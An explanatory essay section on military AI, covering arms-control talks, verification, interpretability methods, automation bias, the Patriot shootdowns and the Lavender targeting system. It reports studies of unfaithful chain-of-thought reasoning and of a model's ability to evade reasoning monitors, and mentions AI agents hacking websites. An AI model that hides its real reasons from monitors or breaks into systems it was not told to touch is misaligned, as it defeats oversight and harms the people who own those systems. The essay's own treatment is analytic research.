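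The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one state can block what all the others want. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. Advocacy groups accused Russia in particular of obstruction, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) attributes the opposition to a wish to develop such weapons with fewer restrictions. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out, which would probably include some of those whose weapons matter most.

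States that hope to gain a military edge would probably oppose a treaty, but so might states with other motives. President Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, including its civilian uses, so his government might have opposed the protocol even without a military rival. A state that refuses to be bound by a treaty can also still test its weapons properly.

### What the United States and China have agreed

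In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation on AI followed until 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That May, Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. China's commerce ministry says the first dialogue took place during trade talks in September (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

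Later that month Trump and Xi announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a further round of dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called this round the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By then they had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious incidents, but what it would cover and how it would work were still unclear.

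The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. When journalists asked Trump what minimal safeguards for AI would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

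In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes a rule that no "major military operation" starts without a human being involved. A general's order to invade would satisfy the rule even if autonomous weapons then chose every target, and so would an analyst's approval of a target after a two-second glance. The rule seems to forbid only a machine starting a major operation on its own, which neither government has shown any wish to allow. The nuclear agreement has the same limit. Both may still be worth having in case a future government feels differently.

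The incident channel could be more useful, at least against unintended escalation. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who gives the example of AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure without orders. Agents from the US company OpenAI had already hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If something similar happened between the two powers, it is unclear how one could convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. A hotline would at least give them a way to try, but it would need someone with authority at each end and some agreement on what counts as an incident.

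Neither government presents these talks as an end to competition. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs had to keep their technological lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in that lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Even governments that wanted such a treaty would struggle to check that the other side was obeying it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with a Cold War treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, as did the neutrons they gave off, so experts built a detector that could tell the missiles apart without dismantling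 them.

Software emits nothing like the neutrons that can help inspectors detect nuclear material. Suppose a treaty allowed drones that wait for an operator's approval before attacking and banned drones that attack without it. The two kinds could have identical airframes, cameras and explosives and differ only in a software setting. An army could change that setting later the same day an inspector confirmed it.

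Access to the code would be of limited help, because a treaty that required a targeting model to be reliable would need inspectors to predict what the model will do in untested situations. Fujimoto and Benz judge that research into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts would generally accept. They add that private companies lead the development of AI, and that the technology may have changed by the time diplomats finish a treaty. Armies would also be reluctant to let inspectors learn where their models fail.

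For these reasons they suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. Scharre recommends that states explain how they test their systems, even if they keep the technical details secret. He thinks spending on test facilities could be more convincing than statements, because promises are easy to make. The spending would give a worried rival some reason to think that an army uses the facilities before every deployment, though it would not prove it.

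### Does talk of a race help to create one?

Scharre advises governments not to speak of an AI arms race, because rivals who believe them may take shortcuts on safety. Following this advice would make no difference if states are in the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, but it could if they are in the stag hunt. With the numbers used for the stag hunt, a state does best to field early once it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. If a few alarming speeches raised its estimate from 40 to 60 percent, the state would change its choice.

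Some historical cases support Scharre's claim. Germany became interested in chemical weapons before the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. When gas was used in the war, soldiers on both sides suffered and neither side gained much. The American missile build-up of the late 1950s rested on a false belief about the Soviet Union. But states form beliefs about rivals from spies, satellites and past behaviour as well as from speeches. Scharre gives no case in which talk of a race by itself led an army to skip tests of an AI system, so his claim is plausible but unproven.

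Officials also have a reason to talk this way. Will Roper, who ran purchasing for the US Air Force, warned in a 2020 article that the only thing worse than fearing AI was fearing not having it. He wanted to get a slow bureaucracy moving, but foreign planners could read the article too.

Defenders of faster adoption reply that rivals remain whether or not anyone mentions them. If Russia and China do test less, a country that holds back alone gives the less careful side an advantage. This is a serious objection to giving up a useful capability altogether, but Scharre does not propose that. It is a much weaker objection to testing a targeting model or checking a fixed target, since neither burdens the army much. Chinese officials can also use the same argument about the United States, which declined to sign in A Coruña and opposed binding rules in Geneva.

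## Why is it hard to say why a model gave a particular output?

Inspectors would struggle to predict what a targeting model will do from its code, and the army that owns the model has much the same problem. The army's engineers can look at every number in the model and still be unable to say why it labelled a particular bus a troop carrier.

### From an image to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A colour image 640 pixels wide and 640 high has red, green and blue values for each pixel, or about 1.2 million numbers. Most vision models are neural networks, which transform these numbers in a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero.

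A unit in an image classifier might have a weight of 1 on one pixel and −1 on the pixel to its right. If the pixels' brightness values are 0.9 and 0.2, the unit outputs 0.7. If they are equally bright, it outputs zero. The unit therefore detects one kind of edge. Later layers combine edges into textures and shapes, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label.

Training, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs labelled images through the network, and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The only criterion is whether the labels are right, so nothing in the process pushes the weights towards an arrangement that people can interpret.

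In a very simple model, the weights explain the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a formula that multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. If one input is heat and its weight is 3, one more unit of heat always adds 3 to the score.

This stops being true once a network replaces negative sums with zero. Suppose a unit adds a value for heat to a value for shape, subtracts 1, and passes on the result if it is above zero, or zero otherwise. The weight on heat is 1. If shape is 0.5, raising heat from 0.4 to 0.5 changes nothing, because the output is zero either way. If shape is 0.9, the same rise in heat lifts the output from 0.3 to 0.4. The same weight therefore matters in one image but not in the other. A vision network can have millions of weights, and few of its units correspond to a simple property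 like heat. A full list of the weights completely describes the calculation, but no single entry explains why the model gave a particular output.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. The owner may keep a system secret, the people examining it may lack the training to understand it, or the model may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access cannot understand it. A government can address the first two by ordering disclosure and paying for training, but these measures do not remove the third.

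Military use adds secrecy to the problem of scale. Governments classify their sensor data and target lists, and companies protect their models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that AI developers hesitate to reveal how their models are built, or the raw reasoning that the models write, partly because rivals could use this information to train their own models. Anthropic has told outside evaluators that it would generally try to share details of a model's design if they were highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it warned of leaks. These examples are civilian, but a military contractor has the same commercial motives and is also bound by state secrecy.

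An investigator who wants to know why software mislabelled a bus needs the image, the exact version of the model and permission to run the image through it. The armed force may hold the image while a contractor holds the model. Officers with clearance to see both may be unable to interpret them without help from specialists, who may not have clearance. The passengers' families will probably not have access to either. Limited access also affects the methods below, since nearly all of them require running the model many times.

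### Dividing a score between two cues

Attribution methods divide a model's score among the features of its input. A popular family of these methods uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among cooperating players. For example, if a model uses engine heat and closeness to an army base to score how likely a vehicle is to be military, these methods divide the score between those two cues.

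| Cues present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Heat only | 0.3 |
| Location only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

If we add heat first, it raises the score by 0.2, and location then raises it by another 0.6. If we add location first, it contributes 0.4, and heat then contributes 0.4. Shapley's rule takes the average over both orders:

heat = (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3

location = (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5

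The shares add up to 0.8, which is the difference between the score with both cues and the score with neither.

Well over half of the rise in the score came from the vehicle's location, and a bus that stops at the base gate every morning would get the same increase for its location. An officer who sees this has a reason to look for other evidence.

The shares do not show whether the vehicle is military, whether location ought to count for so much, or whether the score is calibrated, meaning that nine out of ten vehicles with a score of 0.9 are military. They also do not show what would happen if a cue were missing. Without the location cue, the score falls by 0.6 to 0.3, although location's share is only 0.5. The figures differ because the two cues together add 0.2 more than they do separately, and the rule splits that extra 0.2 equally between them.

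Two models can therefore have identical shares and behave differently. A second model might score 0.1 with neither cue, 0.4 with heat alone, 0.6 with location alone and 0.9 with both. Its shares would also be 0.3 and 0.5. If the software flags every vehicle that scores at least 0.55, the second model flags vehicles parked near the base even when their engines are cold, and the first does not.

A real image may contain many cues, and the number of combinations doubles with each one. Twenty cues would require 1,048,576 scores, so software has to estimate the shares, and SHAP is a widely used method for doing this. Someone must also decide what it means for a cue to be absent. An analyst could replace a warm engine with a cold one, an average one or a blank patch, and each choice might give different shares.

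### Testing pictures that claim to explain

For images, attribution usually produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most for the label. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on the model at all.

The researchers first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change too. Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. The researchers then shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. These networks had learned nothing useful about the link between images and labels and did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided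 Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. Others gave mixed results. One still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although its map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for or against the label. An edge detector, which uses no model or training, produced very similar pictures. An analyst who sees a glowing outline around a tank may therefore be seeing only the tank's edges and learning nothing about the network.

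*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. Its authors built pictures containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Failing the original test therefore does not prove that a method is faulty, perhaps because a picture of a single bird contains little else to highlight. But the authors also admit that nobody knows what the correct map would be, so a method can pass every such test and still be wrong about a particular image.

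### Written reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. This text can look like the reason for the answer. If it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation behind the answer, an officer could read it to find out why a model proposed one course of action over another.

Davies and Bearman describe several ways in which a model's written reasoning can fail to reflect how it reached its answer. The text may justify an answer that earlier computation had already fixed. The model may need to produce the text to get the answer right, even though the words do not describe the computation. In principle, the choice of words could also carry information that a reader would not notice. Researchers need a different test for each of these failures.

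The most common test checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions something that demonstrably changed its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. The written hints took five forms, and they changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. Young then had other language models judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

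| Hint | Acknowledged, according to one judge (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
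| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Results for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent with Claude as the judge, and size did not explain the differences. By that measure, someone reading these chains of thought would miss the real influence about three times in ten on average. The hints that models most often left unmentioned were also the ones an army would find hardest to keep out of a model's input. For example, a note in a file saying that a colonel believes a building is a command post works much like the professor's opinion.

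The judges disagree most about the professor hint. The keyword method counted any mention of an expert as an acknowledgement, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning can mention the professor but support the answer on other grounds, and it is not obvious whether to call that honest. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, whose design Young followed, found that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 percent of the time. Young found 74.8 percent for the same model, and attributes the higher figure to more explicit hints, looser grading and possibly a newer version of the model. No single percentage from such a test deserves much trust, but in both studies the reasoning often left out what had changed the answer.

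In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. An officer whose software shows only the final answer would miss most of these mentions.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but still sometimes reasoned unfaithfully.

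The newest models may be harder to interpret. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI adds that its evidence that such models could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told the model to do so. According to press reports that OpenAI has not fully confirmed, Astra runs data through some of its layers repeatedly, so more computation happens before any text appears. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. However, Anthropic's own audits find less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, though they still find some.

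### Explanations as predictions

Since nobody can observe a model's true reasons directly, some researchers ask instead whether an explanation helps people or software predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question, such as the same patient at a different age, with and without the explanation. The measure is

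gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 0.3. The 18 models' gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation can contain information that an outside observer does not have.

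In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, though, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The stated principle sounds reasonable, and a reader who relied on it would have confidently predicted that the model would choose to drive on again.

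Interpretability research tries to avoid relying on the model's own account by reading its internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three such tools on unexpected behaviour found in ordinary use. In one case, a model from Google's Gemma family was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short piece of code would return. The parameter names "max" and "min" caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made it once in 30 attempts.

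An AI agent then had to predict whether edits like this one would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the three tools than when it read only the conversation. The tools usually detected both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever how one caused the other. When an edit changed the behaviour, one tool's output included such a link in only 0.6 percent of cases.

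The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies in which researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues tested two fairly small language models, so their result may not hold for a vision model in a targeting system. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a tool that finds planted faults will also explain faults that nobody planted.

Anyone with access to the model can also test it directly instead of relying on an explanation, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the parameter names. Their investigations cost one or two dollars each. An analyst could test the suspicious bus in a similar way by masking the engine, moving the vehicle to another background and running the model again. If the label changes whenever the army base is removed, the analyst has learned that the base drove the label. This requires time, an image editor and permission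 to query the model, and is much easier to do after a strike than before one.

### Understanding a system and predicting it

An army might not need to know a model's reasons if it could rely on the outputs. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) separates the demand that AI be predictable from the demand that its reasons be intelligible. Either is possible without the other. A gunner can place a shell accurately from a printed range table while knowing little about aerodynamics, and a meteorologist can understand storms well but still be unable to predict where lightning will strike. In *Mystery Machines*, which announced the study, UNIDIR said it was still unclear how much predictability or intelligibility the law of war requires, or how to measure either.

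The need for an explanation probably differs by use. Software that forecasts engine failures only has to be right often enough to save money. An officer who activates an autonomous weapon needs a reliable forecast of what it will hit, because nobody will be reading explanations when it fires. With decision support, the duty to take precautions requires a check of the target, usually best made with a second image or a source on the ground. An explanation helps mainly by showing which part of the case for attacking is weak. Investigators need explanations most, because a good average record cannot explain why a particular bus was hit.

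Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, argues that the two demands cannot really be separated, because users who do not understand a weapon well enough cannot predict what it will do. The argument is most persuasive when conditions change. Suppose the model in the Shapley example has an excellent record, and then displaced families park their cars beside an army base for safety. An officer who knows how much weight the model gives to location can foresee the danger, but an officer who has only the record cannot, because it dates from a time when civilians kept away from the base.

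Article 36 therefore favours a legal requirement that weapon systems be explicable. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, it acknowledges that the requirement would prohibit some kinds of system, and argues that it would give states something to examine when they review new weapons and help courts judge how armies used permitted systems. How much harm the prohibition might do depends on what replaces the prohibited systems. If a set of rules that anyone can read mislabels five vehicles in a hundred and an opaque network mislabels two, replacing the network with the rules increases the danger because more vehicles are mislabelled.

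Human judgement is partly opaque too, and an analyst's account of why a vehicle looked military may also be a justification after the fact. But a commander can question the analyst, and a colleague may have noticed something different. Copies of one model, by contrast, will make the same mistake about the same image wherever an army uses them.

The case for opacity as a root cause is weaker than its critics often suggest. Removing it makes a wrongful strike less likely only if the readable alternative is about as accurate, or if someone who knew why the model chose a label would have the time and authority to act on it.

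## What happens when people must act on outputs they cannot check?

When software proposes a target, the officer who approves it is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. An officer who can't tell why a model labelled a bus a troop carrier can still look for other evidence, such as a second image or a report from someone nearby. If there is no other evidence, or no time to find it, the officer has to go by a general impression of how reliable the software is.

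### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust one's own judgement over a machine's output despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

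Unwarranted distrust of a system's output can also kill. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

More accurate software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software mislabels 10 percent of targets and reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes, so 2 percent of all targets stay mislabeled. A new version mislabels only 5 percent, but reviewers who rarely see a mistake relax and catch only 40 percent, so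 3 percent stay mislabeled. With these invented figures, the upgrade reduces the mistakes that get past reviewers only if they catch more than 60 percent of the new version's mistakes.

### Experiments on following advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified military task. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and some features partly or wholly hidden.

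In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong and came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, which made eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

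However, these rates include switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who follows software's advice than of who trusts it too much.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9 percent. When only trials with wrong AI advice are counted, a statistical model estimates the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Cadets also switched their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had been well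 tested, but whether it was a human or a machine made little difference.

This suggests that training can reduce automation bias, although Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice answers right against 52 percent for the public, so they may have resisted bad advice partly because they could see that it was bad. Kahn and colleagues still find a difference after adjusting for practice scores. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and neither group was working through hundreds of real targets in a day.

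The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than automation bias. I would not put much weight on this figure, because it seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after hearing it confirmed is not showing distrust. According to the paper, only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer were kept, but it counts 516 trials. That is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, which would be about 519 (236 cadets, five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of rounds).

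Evidence is mixed on whether explanations prevent people from trusting AI too much. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, similarly warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust. But Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations reduced over-reliance when people were solving difficult mazes and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. An analyst may similarly benefit more from software that points to a supposed gun barrel, which the analyst can check in the image, than from a sentence saying that the vehicle "matches a military profile".

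### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide. The Patriot also sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" radio signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad for the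 threat from Iraq, and that the battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment and had poor contact with other units. In the other case, the system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid set off the cascade, and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings made it easier.

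Automation bias is part of the explanation, but the decision to fire on the Tornado was not obviously careless. Two indications agreed, and if the missile had been real, the Patriot crew could have died if they had hesitated. The Patriot classified objects by written rules, so the opacity found in neural networks played no part. Even with a full explanation of the classification, the crew would have learned only that the Tornado's flight path matched the criteria for a missile. A link to another unit with a better view of the airspace would have been more useful.

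### Lavender

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a system that Israel used to find suspected militants in Gaza. The investigation is based on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak explain how they think Lavender works. It gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of links to a militant group, and people above a chosen threshold become potential targets. A lower threshold produces more potential targets and probably more mistakes. Human Rights Watch identified being in a group chat with a suspect and frequently changing phone or address as possible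 grounds for suspicion, but cautioned that the exact inputs were not known. Many civilians change address because the war has displaced much of the population.

According to +972 Magazine, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, found that roughly 90 percent were affiliated with a militant group, and then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists. Officers did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes a passage in which one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. That check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian.

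At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At ten minutes each, 50 analysts could do it in a little over two weeks. The names did not all arrive at once and some targets would have moved, but these figures are no evidence that longer checks were impossible for an army of Israel's size.

The officers also said that the army permitted strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 along with a senior commander. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), a source told The Guardian that expensive bombs were not worth using on unimportant people. None of these decisions depended on how Lavender calculated a score. A lower limit on civilian deaths would have ruled out many of the strikes, even with the same list.

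The Israeli military, or IDF, rejects this account. In its reply to The Guardian, it calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it says it assesses the expected civilian harm of every strike individually. In a later statement, the IDF calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously. This denial does not address the officers' claim that people approved the software's choices with very little scrutiny. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two accounts, observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

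The army and the officers may disagree partly because the army is describing what its rules required and the officers are describing what they did. Analysts may skip independent checks that an army has ordered, especially if their superiors constantly press them for more targets, as one of the anonymous officers said in testimony that Ynetnews repeats. But the two sides directly contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts who is a militant, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what the officers said.

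Later reporting has not settled the matter. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, think the claim that officers had only seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, a Turkish state broadcaster's critical summary of that investigation, reports that soldiers used facial recognition to compare photographs taken inside homes with the Lavender database. This is a more serious check than a glance, but it confirms only that the man in the house is the man on the list, not that he belongs on it. A 2026 documentary, *Naza*, adds testimony from soldiers, and *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that nobody outside the army has audited the reported error rate.

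The TRT World article also describes software that estimated how many people remained in part of northern Gaza by counting active mobile phones. If less than a quarter of the population seemed to be there, the software cleared the bombing of 50 buildings. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 residents had stayed, but only 200 had a working phone. Software that counted each phone as one person would estimate that 20 percent had stayed, below the 25 percent limit, when the true share was 40 percent. An officer who saw only the result could not detect the error.

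If the officers' account of Lavender is right, "automation bias" is a slightly misleading name for what happened. An officer whose superiors have told him to accept a list may do so without overestimating the software's reliability. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that if procedures demand too much trust, the senior people who wrote them are at fault for the resulting errors.

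### Who is responsible for the mistakes

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it. With an ordinary machine, someone usually can. An operator who ignores the manual is to blame for the accident, and if the operator follows the manual and the machine fails anyway, the manufacturer may be. But a machine that learns while in use can change its behaviour in ways neither could have predicted. Then neither has enough control to deserve the blame, and society must either do without such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

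Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked whom we could hold responsible:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people, and they could not predict its choices once it had learned from experience.
- The commander ordered the weapon into battle, but the order did not determine which people it would attack.
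- The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

Lavender differs from such weapons because, on every account, a person approved each target. Matthias's argument also applies less well to a model that stops learning before the army deploys it, because the army can test the same version it will use. But an analyst who cannot see a model's reasons or look at other evidence has little more control than Sparrow's commander over whether the target is right.

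One reply is that commanders are responsible for choosing to use an unreliable tool. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong can predict, without understanding the model, that a list of 37,000 will contain about 3,700 mistakes, even if he can't tell which names are wrong. Sparrow considered a version of this reply, since commanders already accept responsibility for artillery shells that go astray, but he thought it became less fair as weapons made more of their own choices. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that handing a task to a machine can move responsibility from one person to another but never remove it, and that no one should use a system without a minimal understanding of the mistakes it makes.

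I find this reply convincing when the commander knew the error rate or could have asked for it. It is less convincing if a contractor conceals poor test results, but then the contractor is to blame. That leaves mistakes that no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed. Ordinary weapons cause some accidents like this too, and we do not usually think it wrong to use them for that reason alone. The responsibility gap for decision-support systems is therefore real, but probably much smaller than the one Sparrow described for autonomous weapons. Moral responsibility doesn't guarantee a conviction, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge.

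Blame may fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An analyst who approves hundreds of targets a day could easily become a moral crumple zone, because the record of each strike includes the analyst's name but not the names of the people who set the quota, the threshold and the time for review.

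Sometimes nobody takes the blame. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* reports that Israel had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of strikes, and had tried no senior officer. The article is a Turkish state broadcaster's openly partisan account of a newer +972 investigation. If it is accurate, the philosophical puzzle is not the main obstacle to accountability. An investigator would not need to understand Lavender to find out who approved its use and who set the limits on civilian deaths.

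### When accuracy might be enough

Some critics think it is wrong in itself to kill someone because of an output that nobody can explain. But suppose two equally accurate systems select the same enemy tank, and people can follow the reasoning of only one. It is hard to say how using the opaque system would wrong the tank's crew more than using the other, since armies do not owe an explanation to the enemy soldiers they shell.

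The objection is stronger when the target is a man at home with his family. Nothing visible marks him as a fighter, so a high score may be the only evidence against him. An army ought to have grounds for killing him that a person can examine and dispute. An intercepted order or a reliable witness could provide those grounds, and the army would then not need to explain the score. Explaining the score would also not be enough if the explanation was that he had changed his phone twice.

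Writing about medicine in 2019, Alex London made the best-known case for valuing accuracy over explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about how the body works have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that testing a medical AI system carefully, for its intended purpose and patients, matters more than being able to explain it.

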